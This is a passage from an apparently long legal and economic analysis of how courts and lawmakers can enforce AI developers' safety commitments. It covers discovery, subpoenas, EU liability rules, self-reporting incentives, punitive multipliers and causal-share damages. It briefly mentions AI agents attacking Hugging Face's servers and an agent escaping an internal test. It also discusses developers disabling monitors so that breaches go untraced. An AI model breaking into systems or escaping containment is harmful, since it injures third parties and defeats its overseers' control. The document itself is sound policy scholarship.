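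The average score was 53.3%, so the researchers found no adequate public proof for about 224 of the 480 combinations. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section; the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

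A score of zero does not prove a breach, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A point does not prove much either. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full points for marking such content. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A claimant could not win a case on these scores, but they suggest how little an outsider can verify when nobody has the power to demand records.

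Vague commitments also make breach hard to prove. The two scorers read the same kind of public material but differed on almost a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments were so vague. Wang and colleagues ask, for example, what would count as enough progress on privacy. Even if a developer handed over every document it has, the parties would still argue about whether it had kept such a promise.

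### Ways to get the records

The most powerful tool is pre-trial disclosure, which American courts call discovery. Each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and make its staff available for questioning under oath. Disclosure can reach all the records described above, as well as others that a claimant did not know to ask for, since one email tends to mention another.

A developer can resist discovery in several ways. It can try to have the case dismissed early, because a claimant in an American federal court must set out facts that make its claim plausible before it gets any discovery, which is difficult if the facts are in the developer's files. A developer can also have its lawyers commission the investigation into an incident and then claim that the report is privileged. Capital One tried this after a data breach in 2019, but a court ordered it to hand over the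 report in 2020 because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Developers that plan their investigations around this ruling may be able to keep their reports privileged.

The records may also no longer exist. A company generally has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes its monitoring logs after 30 days, before anyone has noticed any harm, would probably escape this penalty.

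Even with complete records, a claimant may struggle to find an expert who is able and willing to explain them in court. Ramakrishnan points out that alumni of the big AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations, that some of these experts probably still hold shares in their former employers, and that the organisations depend on the companies for access to models.

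Public authorities can demand documents before they sue. California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 as part of an inquiry, announced in August, into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Subpoenas can reveal breaches that no victim has noticed. If a company responds slowly, narrowly or with heavy redactions, as the state alleges OpenAI did, the authority has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Victims rarely see much of what the authority collects until it files a case.

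Audits can find a breach before it does any harm. An auditor who samples the logs each month would notice that the monitors had been off for a week. A large customer such as the bank can put a right to audit in its contract, but people with no contract have to rely on audits that the developer commissions. The developer chooses the auditor and the scope of those audits, and a review limited to procedure, like Anthropic's, does not establish whether the safeguards work.

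Incident reports are useful because they record a date and an early version of events that the developer cannot easily change later. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the Act exempts those reports from the state's public records law, so a victim may not learn that a report about their case exists. A developer can also decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold, and outsiders have little chance of checking that decision.

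Whistleblowers can explain why a company did something, which documents often don't. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, are suing OpenAI. Ramakrishnan reports their allegation that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. If the allegation is true, people inside the company could confirm it. Companies have used contracts to discourage such testimony. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. SB 53's protections against retaliation apply mainly to staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed that the monitors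 were off may have to rely on older whistleblower laws.

### Presumptions in American courts

Judges can also let a claimant win without the missing records. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend this idea to AI. A claimant could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or if it plainly violated a clear expectation of safety. An agent that breaks into another company's servers would easily meet the first condition. Courts already do something similar for products that obviously malfunction.

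American courts have also relaxed the proof of causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required when there was no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that switches off a monitor likewise removes both the protection and the record of what went wrong, so a victim in California could ask the court to make the developer disprove causation.

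Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that developers should face strict liability rather than negligence liability, because victims will often be unable to prove that more testing would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have usually overcome this problem, and cites a federal appeal court's ruling in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Under that ruling, if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Past cases support his reply, but it mostly helps claimants who can already prove the breach, because judges are more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. That evidence is usually in the developer's files.

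### The EU's new product liability rules

European claimants have generally had much less access to their opponents' documents. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes this for defective products, including software. It covers products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had until 9 December to write it into national law. A model already on sale in the EU in September stays under the old rules unless a later version counts as a new product.

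Suppose that in 2027 a woman in Lyon buys an AI agent whose developer advertises that it monitors every session. She asks it to tidy her computer, and it erases 15 years of family photographs. Her claim would go through these steps:

1. She shows that she has the right kind of claim. Only individuals can sue, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Her photographs qualify.
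2. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the advertisement, her instructions to the agent and the empty folder.
3. She asks the court to order disclosure, and the developer must hand over the relevant evidence it has. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that she can easily understand, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of logs.
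4. She proves that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. She doesn't have to prove carelessness. The court considers how the developer presented the product, so the promise of monitoring helps her. It must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
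5. She proves that the defect caused the loss. The court presumes this once she has established the defect, if the damage is typical of it.
6. If she still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for example because the system is too complex, she has a fallback. She must show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes whichever of them she could not prove.
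7. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that she deleted the folder herself.

The last step gives developers a reason to keep good logs, since a company without them cannot easily rebut anything. But the presumption for withholding evidence may not apply to a developer that never kept logs, because developers only have to disclose evidence at their disposal. The woman would then have to argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, or use the fallback.

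Breaking a voluntary safety commitment does not by itself trigger a presumption, because the commitment is not a mandatory rule. The developer escapes liability if it proves that it never marketed the product or put it into service, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if a software update under its control caused it. Its terms of service cannot limit what it owes the claimant.

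Neither Hugging Face nor the bank could use these rules, because they are companies. The rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that escapes from an internal test either, because nobody has yet put it on the market. The new rules are therefore strong when a consumer product does ordinary damage, but they help little with the containment breaches that worry safety researchers most.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

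A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, its disclosure rules would have applied only to high-risk AI systems, while its burden-of-proof rules would have applied to any AI system.

A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty in question, though the company could have rebutted this (EU Law Analysis, 2023). The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) also describes a presumption of causation. If a victim showed that someone was at fault for not complying with an obligation relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with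 the AI's performance was reasonably likely, the court could have presumed that the failure caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted this by proving, for example, that something else caused it.

Even this would have helped only some victims of broken safety commitments. The obligation had to be legal, so a purely voluntary promise would not have been enough, and a general-purpose model does not automatically count as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A European company that suffers a loss like the bank's therefore depends on its contract and national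 law.

### What forced disclosure costs

Some of the records that would prove a breach are dangerous to share. An attacker can learn from a monitor's logs which behaviour the monitor misses, and a detailed report on a model's hacking ability may partly serve as instructions for hacking. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about how model weights are protected could weaken that protection. Courts can restrict documents to lawyers and experts, or appoint a neutral expert to inspect them on site. These measures solve most of the problem at some expense, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Judges should be sceptical when a developer says that a simple fact, such as whether a monitor was on, is too sensitive to disclose.

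Lawsuits may also discourage companies from creating the records. A developer that tests thoroughly and writes down what it finds can point to its diligence in court, but it also gives claimants evidence that it knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is especially worrying in AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. He adds that a developer may even prefer to publish a model's weights, which is riskier, because the victims of a cyberattack would then find it much harder to show which model the attacker used. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log how people use it.

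Aviation has partly dealt with the incentive to stay ignorant by separating accident investigation from liability. American law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in damages suits, but courts still admit its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI incidents would let engineers speculate freely about causes without hiding from victims what happened. Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could instead impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had failed to look for the harm or disclose it. He doubts this would fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant.

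A developer that knows of its breach must decide whether to report it. Take the $100m loss from the worked example, and suppose again that victims trace only one harmful breach in four. A developer that reports the breach pays $100m, while one that stays silent expects to pay 0.25 × $100m = $25m. Silence therefore saves $75m on average, and SB 53's penalties barely reduce that saving.

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) analyses the choice between reporting a violation and keeping quiet in general terms. Offenders will report themselves if the sanction for doing so is no higher than the average sanction they can expect if they keep quiet. The state then spends less on catching people, and offenders face a certain payment instead of an uncertain one. Deterrence need not suffer, because the sanction for reporting can be set equal to that average.

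With damages, the easiest way to create this difference is to charge more to developers that hide a breach. Under a damages multiplier of four, a developer that hid its breach and had a 25% chance of being caught would pay 0.25 × $400m = $100m on average. A developer that reported its breach would pay the ordinary $100m. A multiplier slightly above four would therefore favour reporting, and the victims of a developer that reported would still receive their full loss.

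This works less well when developers know how likely they are to be caught. Suppose half of them have left clear traces and face a 40% chance, while the other half have hidden the breach well and face 10%. The average is still 25%. If the loss is $100m and the multiplier is four, a developer in the first group expects to pay $160m if it stays silent, so it reports. A developer in the second group expects to pay only $40m, so it stays silent. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, study offenders who learn their own chances only after the offence, and find that the best discount for reporting shrinks as those chances become more varied, at least when they are spread evenly over a range. To get the second group to report, a court would need a multiplier above ten, which means damages of more than $1bn. The alternative is to charge less than $40m to developers that report,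 and someone else would have to pay the victims the remaining $60m or more.

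## Setting the sum when compliance costs are private

Once a claimant has proved breach and causation, the court has to set damages. Economists have shown that a judge can often get developers to spend the right amount on safety without knowing their compliance costs, which only the developers know, if the damages correctly reflect the harm. Several common ways of calculating damages do not reflect it correctly.

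### Why a court can do without the developer's costs

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the argument, which the economist John Prather Brown first proved in 1973. Suppose a developer spends *x* on preventing harm. The probability of harm is *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If harm occurs, outsiders lose *H* and the developer pays damages of *D*. The developer wants to minimise its own expected cost,

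*x* + *p*(*x*)*D*,

while society wants to minimise the expected cost to everyone,

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

If the court sets damages *D* equal to the harm *H*, the developer's expected total cost equals society's, so the same level of precaution minimizes both. The developer stops spending on precaution when another dollar would reduce expected damages by less than a dollar. The court therefore has to observe only *H*, not the developer's compliance costs.

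Suppose outsiders stand to lose $100m. A developer can cut the chance of that loss from 30% to 18% with its first $5m, to 11% with its next $5m and to 8% with another $5m. If damages are $100m, these steps save it $12m, $7m and $3m in expected damages, so it stops after the second, having spent $10m. A competitor's older systems are harder to secure. Its first $5m cuts the chance from 30% to 24% and its next $5m to 20%, which saves $6m and then $4m, so it stops at $5m. Both stop where society would want them to, because another $5m would prevent less than $5m in expected losses. The court can set these damages without knowing either company's compliance costs.

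Any other sum distorts the developer's choice of precautions. If the court awarded only $50m, the second step would save the developer with the newer systems $3.5m in expected damages. The developer would therefore skip that step, although it would prevent $7m of expected harm. If the court awarded $200m, the same developer would also take the third step, spending $5m to prevent $3m of expected harm.

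Under negligence, the court must also determine how much care the defendant took. Shavell points out that the legal standard leaves out anything the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. For a developer, the equivalent might be how hard its testers tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to try hard even if nobody could tell whether it did.

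The result assumes that the court can measure the harm, that victims trace every harmful case to the developer, that the developer can pay in full, and that victims can do nothing to protect themselves. These assumptions often fail. For example, a developer facing a loss larger than its assets will spend too little on compliance.

### The worked example under different rules

In the worked example, where the safeguard's cost *c* lies between $0 and $50m, the right cut-off cost is $20m. Under a rule with a different cut-off, some developers choose wrongly. If the cut-off is $30m, for instance, developers with costs between $20m and $30m keep a commitment that costs more than it is worth. They account for 10/50 of the possible cases, and the waste averages $5m, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $5m = $1m a year. In general, the efficiency loss in millions of dollars, meaning the amount by which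 the expected total exceeds the best possible $26m, is

(cut-off − 20)² / 100.

The table applies this to each rule. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| What the developer pays | Expected payment if it keeps the commitment | Expected payment if it breaks the commitment | Cut-off cost | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All harm, breach or not | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
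| All harm, only after a breach | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Causal share of the harm (66.7), only after a breach | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The cost it saved, only if harm occurs | 0 | 0.3*c* | 0 | 4 |
| A sure charge of 25 for any breach | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Causal share, when victims trace one harmful breach in four | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| The same with a multiplier of four (266.7) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

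A developer that pays for all the harm its system causes expects to pay $30m if it breaks the commitment and $10m if it keeps it. The $20m difference equals the harm that the safeguard prevents, so the developer keeps the commitment only when compliance costs less than $20m, which is the right cut-off. Few claims currently make developers pay for all the harm. In contract and negligence, a developer that keeps its promises usually pays nothing. If harm follows a breach, it pays the whole $100m, because the breach more likely than not caused the loss. A developer that breaks the commitment therefore expects to pay $30m, including $10m for losses that would have happened anyway. As a result, developers with compliance costs between $20m and $30m keep a commitment that they should drop. The resulting loss is $1m, compared with $4m if nobody is ever liable, so ordinary damages capture three-quarters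 of the possible gain, provided that victims win every case they should win.

Judges could produce a worse result by asking whether the precaution was reasonable. The safeguard's average cost exceeds its benefit, so a judge who pictured a typical developer would conclude that reasonable care did not require it. No developer would then pay damages or install the safeguard, and the loss would be $4m. If the judge instead treated the promise as the standard, every developer that broke it would pay full damages, and the loss would fall to $1m. Shavell similarly finds that when a court must apply one standard to injurers whose costs differ, the best standard is at least as strict as the one that suits the average injurer.

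### Paying only the causal share

The $1m loss disappears if a developer in breach pays only for the harm its breach added. The causal share is two-thirds, so the developer pays $66.7m. Its expected payment is 0.30 × $66.7m = $20m, which equals what the safeguard would have saved.

This also solves a problem with the more-likely-than-not test. When a safeguard would only have cut the risk from 30% to 20%, every claim fails under that test, so damages give developers no reason to install the safeguard at any price, although it prevents $10m of expected loss. If developers paid one-third of the harm in every case, the cut-off would rise from zero to the correct $10m. Shavell likewise argues that damages proportional to the probability of causation can give the same incentives as if the cause were certain.

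American courts have accepted the idea in a few areas. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the daughters of women who had taken a harmful drug could not tell which company had made it, and the California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Many states also let patients recover a proportion of their loss when a doctor's mistake has reduced their chance of survival. A claimant against an AI developer could cite these cases, but courts have rarely applied them outside their original fields.

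Calculating a causal share takes more information than paying for all harm, because the court has to estimate the chance of harm both with and without the safeguard. A rough estimate may be good enough, though. If the court wrongly concluded that the safeguard would have cut the risk to 5%, it would award $83.3m and the cut-off would rise to $25m, but that mistake would cost only $0.25m a year. Victims may find the award harder to accept. A company that lost $100m collects $66.7m because nobody can tell whether it is among the third of victims that would have been harmed anyway.

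The two rules with no loss in the table also affect which products developers launch. Suppose a product will earn $15m before the cost of an $8m safeguard. Even with the safeguard, its expected harm to outsiders is $10m, so launching it makes society $3m worse off. If the developer pays only after a breach, it launches, keeps its commitment and earns $7m. If it pays for all harm, it would lose $3m, so it does not launch. Shavell shows that negligence has this weakness in general, because injurers who take enough care pay for none of the remaining harm and so do too much of the risky activity.

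Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers negligence for advanced AI models, partly because they benefit people who never pay the developer. If the product in this example gave outsiders $5m of free benefits, launching it would leave society $2m better off, but a developer liable for all the harm would still hold it back. This is a fair objection to making developers pay for all the harm, but a much weaker defence of skipping a promised safeguard, because the public usually gets the same benefits from the model with its monitors running.

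### Harm that is hard to measure

Courts do not need to measure every loss exactly. A developer rarely knows in advance whether an escaped agent will damage a hospital or a bakery, so the average loss determines how careful it is. Shavell concludes that awarding the average loss gives the same incentive as awarding the actual loss. He suggests that courts could use rough averages, even figures from a table, when injurers could not have foreseen the size of the loss. Accuracy matters more if the developer's care affects the size of the loss, as it would with a switch that stops an agent before it reaches more machines.

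Damages that leave out part of the harm reduce efficiency. If half the $100m consists of lost sales that a court refuses to compensate, a developer that pays for all recognised harm has a cut-off of $10m and the efficiency loss is $1m. Ceilings on damages have the same effect. Courts often exclude losses they consider too speculative, but Shavell thinks a rough estimate may be better than leaving them out.

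Legal costs are part of the harm too. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. Suppose each side in the worked example spends $10m on lawyers whenever a loss occurs. Each loss then costs society $120m, and the safeguard is worth 0.2 × $120m = $24m. A developer that pays $100m in damages and its own lawyers has a cut-off of only $22m. Adding the victim's legal costs to the award would raise the cut-off to $24m. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, so damages are slightly too low even when the court measures the loss perfectly.

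The developer's own view of the danger also matters, because it compares its costs with the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk of a $100m loss from 30% to 10%, but the developer sincerely believes that it cuts the risk from 15% to 5%. If damages equal the loss, the developer expects the safeguard to save it $10m and won't spend more than that. A court would have to award $200m to make it willing to spend up to $20m, the amount by which the safeguard actually reduces the expected loss. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient Liability Law When Parties Genuinely Disagree*, argues that strict liability damages should exceed the victim's loss when the injurer is more optimistic about the risk than the victim, and fall below it when the injurer is more pessimistic. A developer's optimism would be hard to prove in court, but developers disagree publicly about how dangerous their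 models are, and the same award will influence them differently.

### Breaches that nobody traces

Suppose that a developer in breach owes the causal share, but victims trace only one harmful breach in four. The developer then expects to pay $5m instead of $20m, so it keeps the commitment only if the safeguard costs $5m or less. The loss is $2.25m, more than half of society's loss under no liability. Multiplying damages by four raises the award to $266.7m, brings the expected payment back to $20m and removes the loss.

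Polinsky and Shavell's central argument in *Punitive Damages* (1998) is that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They also mention malicious acts, whose perpetrators may gain something that society should not count as a benefit. Shavell gives the example of a company that dumps toxic waste at night, which should pay extra. A company that causes harm in plain view should not, however badly it behaved, because it already expects to pay.

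The court has to judge the developer's chance of escaping liability as it stood when the developer decided how careful to be. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, warns against counting evidence that turned up by luck. In every case that ends in a judgment, someone traced the harm, so a court that looked only at the facts in front of it would always put the chance of escape at zero and never use a multiplier. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, the judge would ask how often a victim of such an attack could identify the company behind the agents. Even OpenAI needed about a week to identify its own models, which suggests that victims often could not.

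American courts base punitive damages mainly on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. Calandrillo (2010) argues in *Penalizing Punitive Damages* that this is backwards. He would award them against a defendant that had escaped liability by luck, even if its behaviour was not outrageous, and he warns that large awards for merely offensive conduct lead to excessive caution and higher prices. On his view, a developer that hid an ordinary lapse should pay more than one that openly abandoned a safeguard out of greed.

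The US Supreme Court also limits the size of these awards. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), it capped punitive damages in maritime cases at the amount of the compensatory damages. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, criticise the Court for deriving this cap from the median ratio in samples of verdicts, which they say has no sound scientific basis. If the same cap applied in the worked example, a victim could collect at most twice $66.7m, the cut-off would be $10m, and the loss would be $1m. Outside maritime law, the Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards would satisfy the Constitution if their ratio to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. A multiplier of four makes punitive damages three times the compensatory sum, which is within that range. A multiplier well above ten, for breaches that victims almost never trace, would probably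 be unconstitutional.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held there that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. A developer would argue that a multiplier does this, since it makes the developer pay for harm to the three in four victims who never sued. The claimant could reply that the multiplier is meant to deter the developer rather than punish it, but it is unclear whether a court would accept the distinction.

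Craswell's more basic objection is that a multiplier is often unnecessary, because careful defendants are less likely to be held liable, though he accepts that one calculated separately for each defendant works. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6m of damage, and a precaution would reduce the damage to $5m. The precaution is worth 1% of $1m, or $10,000. If a leak would make the firm liable 25% of the time without the precaution and 10% with it, the precaution cuts the firm's expected payment from $15,000 to $5,000. That is the correct saving of $10,000, without a multiplier. A fixed multiplier of four would raise the saving to $40,000 and make the firm far too cautious. Antitrust law's triple damages are a fixed multiplier.

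With AI systems, keeping a commitment may instead make liability more likely, because monitors produce logs that help victims trace a loss. Suppose developers must pay for all harm, whether or not they breach, and victims trace 50% of losses when the monitors are on but only 10% when they are off. A developer that keeps its commitment expects to pay 0.1 × 0.5 × $100m = $5m on top of the safeguard's cost, while one that breaks it expects to pay 0.3 × 0.1 × $100m = $3m. Every developer would switch the monitors off even if they were free. Applying the same multiplier to both would widen the gap. A multiplier of two for developers that keep the commitment and ten for those that break it would restore the cut-off of $20m, but the court would have to know both tracing rates.

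Charging only after a breach avoids this problem, because a developer that kept its commitment owes nothing, whatever its logs show. In the same case, a developer in breach would owe ten times the causal share, and the cut-off would again be $20m. This is a strong reason to prefer the causal share to payment for all harm when the commitment is about monitoring or record-keeping.

Multipliers also affect customers, who ultimately pay for the damages a company owes them, as Craswell notes. If defects cause $5m of harm and a quarter of victims recover, prices have to cover $1.25m. With a multiplier of four, prices have to cover $5m, and the victims who sue successfully collect four times their loss while the rest get nothing. Customers might reasonably not want to pay higher prices for a chance at such a payout. This objection doesn't apply to strangers like Hugging Face, who don't pay the developer's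 prices. Polinsky and Shavell add that extra damages against a corporation often fall on shareholders and customers rather than on the employees at fault. That makes multipliers less effective as punishment, but they can still deter, because a company that expects to pay more has a reason to spend more on safety.

### Paying for the harm or surrendering the gain

Disgorgement, which California and Florida both want from OpenAI, is a poor way to influence safety spending when compliance costs are private. If a developer surrenders the cost *c* it saved only when harm occurs, which is 30% of the time, it expects to pay 0.3*c* for saving *c*. Every developer therefore breaks the commitment, whatever the safeguard costs. Society loses $4m a year, the same as if there were no law.

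*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives a similar example. An act gains someone $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. Someone who must give up the gain when harm occurs expects to pay $50 and goes ahead, while someone who must pay for the harm expects to pay $250 and does not.

Their main argument for basing damages on harm rather than gain is that courts make mistakes, and it applies even when harm is certain. Suppose a person gains $1,000 from a harmful act, and the court estimates the gain at $950 and charges that amount. The person keeps $50 and so commits the act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the court charges for the harm instead, it can greatly underestimate a $200,000 loss and still deter someone who has only $1,000 to gain.

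Polinsky and Shavell calculate the outcome for a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. They assume that people are liable only for acts that the court judges to do more harm than good, and that people can predict the court's errors. With errors of up to $1 in measuring both, total welfare falls by 32% if the court sets damages equal to its estimate of the gain, and by less than 1% if it uses its estimate of the harm. If the error in the harm can be as large as $25 while the error in the gain stays within $1, the losses are 35% and 4%. These figures depend on the assumed distributions, but the reason for the difference is general. When damages are based on the gain, a small underestimate makes even the most harmful acts profitable. When they are based on the harm, a small underestimate makes an act profitable only if its gain was almost as large as its harm, so little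 welfare is lost.

The worked example is an extreme case because the developer's gain from breach is its compliance cost, which the court cannot see. Suppose the state discovers every breach and takes the saving whether or not harm occurs. If it underestimates the saving by 1%, every developer breaks the commitment, and society loses $4m. If it overestimates the saving by 1%, every developer keeps the commitment, even those whose safeguard costs $50m, and society loses $9m. If a court instead made developers pay for all harm but valued the $100m harm at $80m, developers would comply only when the safeguard cost them less than $16m, and society would lose $0.16m. The state is also likely to underestimate the saving, because the developer supplies most of the evidence about it.

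Polinsky and Shavell suggest that under negligence a court could take the defendant's gain plus a margin for error. The sums would usually be smaller than the harm, which might reduce legal costs. In the worked example, this would make every developer comply, even those with very high costs, because the court cannot identify and excuse them. Disgorgement with a margin therefore suits promises that nobody should break, however much compliance costs, especially if a breach has not yet caused any harm on which to base damages.

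### Prices and prohibitions

A legislature that knew only the range of compliance costs might charge $25m, the average cost, for every breach. If the state discovered every breach, developers with costs below $25m would comply, and the loss would be $0.25m. A charge of $20m, the expected harm that the safeguard prevents, would do better. But the $25m charge is still better than compelling everyone to comply, which loses $9m, because developers with the highest costs can pay the charge instead.

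In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes prices, which people pay for doing something permitted, from sanctions, which are penalties for doing something forbidden. He advises lawmakers to use prices when they can measure the harm but do not know the best conduct, and sanctions when they know the best conduct but cannot measure the harm.

A sanction need not be exact. Craswell explains that if people know precisely what the law requires and can be sure of escaping liability by complying, any penalty above a certain minimum has the same effect, and lawmakers could raise it without limit. Suppose the possible loss in the worked example were $300m instead of $100m. The safeguard would prevent 0.2 × $300m = $60m of expected loss, more than it could ever cost, so every developer should install it. Any penalty above $50m that was sure to be imposed would achieve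 this, and nobody would need to know a developer's true cost. A charge of $25m would now be a serious mistake, because half of all developers would pay it instead of complying, and society would lose $11.25m a year.

High penalties become risky if honest developers may be held liable by mistake. Craswell shows that each increase in the penalty then makes people more cautious, and a vague commitment can make them too cautious. Shavell adds that injurers who fear a court's error often take more care than the law requires. A developer threatened with an enormous penalty for failing to monitor "adequately" might shut down useful products to avoid liability. The same penalty for failing to switch the monitor on would not have this effect, since any competent developer can tell whether a monitor is on.

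Martin Weitzman found in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when a regulator is unsure about costs, a price works better if each additional unit of safety brings roughly the same benefit, while a fixed requirement works better if the benefit changes sharply around some level. Customer records leaked by one developer do about the same harm however many other developers leak theirs, so a price suits that risk. But suppose ten developers each hold a model that has produced instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. One leak would make the instructions available to everyone, so a price that led only nine of the developers to secure their models would achieve little.

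Contract lawyers distinguish liability rules, which let a party break a contract if it pays compensation, from property rules, which stop it from doing so without the other side's consent. Mahoney (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, explains that a large enough penalty works as a property rule, because a party that wants to be released has to buy the other side's consent. In the bank example, suppose monitoring costs the developer $35m a year and is worth $20m to the bank. The developer could pay the bank $25m to give up monitoring, and both would be better off. A developer whose agents might attack any company on the internet cannot negotiate with all its possible victims, so a property rule protecting them is in practice a prohibition.

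### When victims can protect themselves

The analysis so far has assumed that victims cannot influence their losses, but a company can back up its records or restrict what an AI agent can access. Full compensation can remove its reason to do so. Mahoney illustrates the problem with a buyer who orders a machine for $250. The machine is worth $300 to the buyer, or $375 if the buyer first spends $50 adapting its factory. Production costs the seller either $200 or $400, and the buyer may be unable to check which.

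Expectation damages work well when only the seller knows its costs. If the buyer has adapted the factory and the seller breaks the contract, the seller owes $375 − $250 = $125. The seller therefore delivers when production costs $200 and breaks the contract when it costs $400, which is the better result for the two together. But the buyer always adapts the factory, because it gets the extra $75 either through the machine or through damages. If high and low costs are equally likely, the adaptation adds an average of only $37.50 to their combined gains, which is less than the $50 it costs. Mahoney concludes that no measure of damages produces both the right decisions about breach and the right investment by the victim.

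A bank that relied on a developer's monitors could waste money in the same way, for example by building a service that only works if the monitors never stop. It might also neglect its own protection. Suppose outsiders in the worked example could halve their loss to $50m by spending $3m a year on backups. This would save them $5m on average if the developer keeps its commitment and $15m if it doesn't, so the backups are worth buying either way. But if the developer must fully compensate them for any harm, they have no financial reason to buy the backups, and the expected total remains $26m.

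The court can correct this by awarding only the $50m that a careful victim would have lost. Outsiders then buy the backups. The developer's cut-off falls to $10m, which is correct because the safeguard now prevents only 0.2 × $50m of expected loss. The expected total, including the backups, drops to $17m. Shavell shows that a defence of contributory negligence, which denies damages to careless victims, can also lead both sides to take proper care. In either case the court has to know what victims could have done and what it would have cost. A company in Hugging Face's position could expect detailed questions about how it protected its credentials.

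These rules control how carefully each side acts but not how much risky activity it undertakes. Shavell proves that no liability rule that depends only on the two sides' care can lead both to choose the right levels of care and activity. If the injurer bears the cost of the remaining accidents, victims expose themselves to risk too often, and if victims bear it, injurers engage in too much risky activity. Both sides would have the right incentives if the injurer paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses. But victims would then get no compensation, which few people would accept for losses caused by a company's broken promise.

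Damages are harder still to set when both sides invest and one later acquires private information. Bag (2010), in *Whither Contract Damages*, models a buyer and a seller who both invest before the seller privately learns its production cost. He finds that the damages courts normally award often fail to give both parties the right incentives, even when the court can verify the buyer's loss, and that renegotiating after the seller learns its cost does not restore efficiency. If the buyer's valuation is private, the court may not be able to assess expectation damages at all. Bag concludes that a sum the parties design themselves always does better than one set by the court, but only victims who have a contract with the developer can agree on such a sum.

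## Fixing the sum in advance or measuring the loss afterwards

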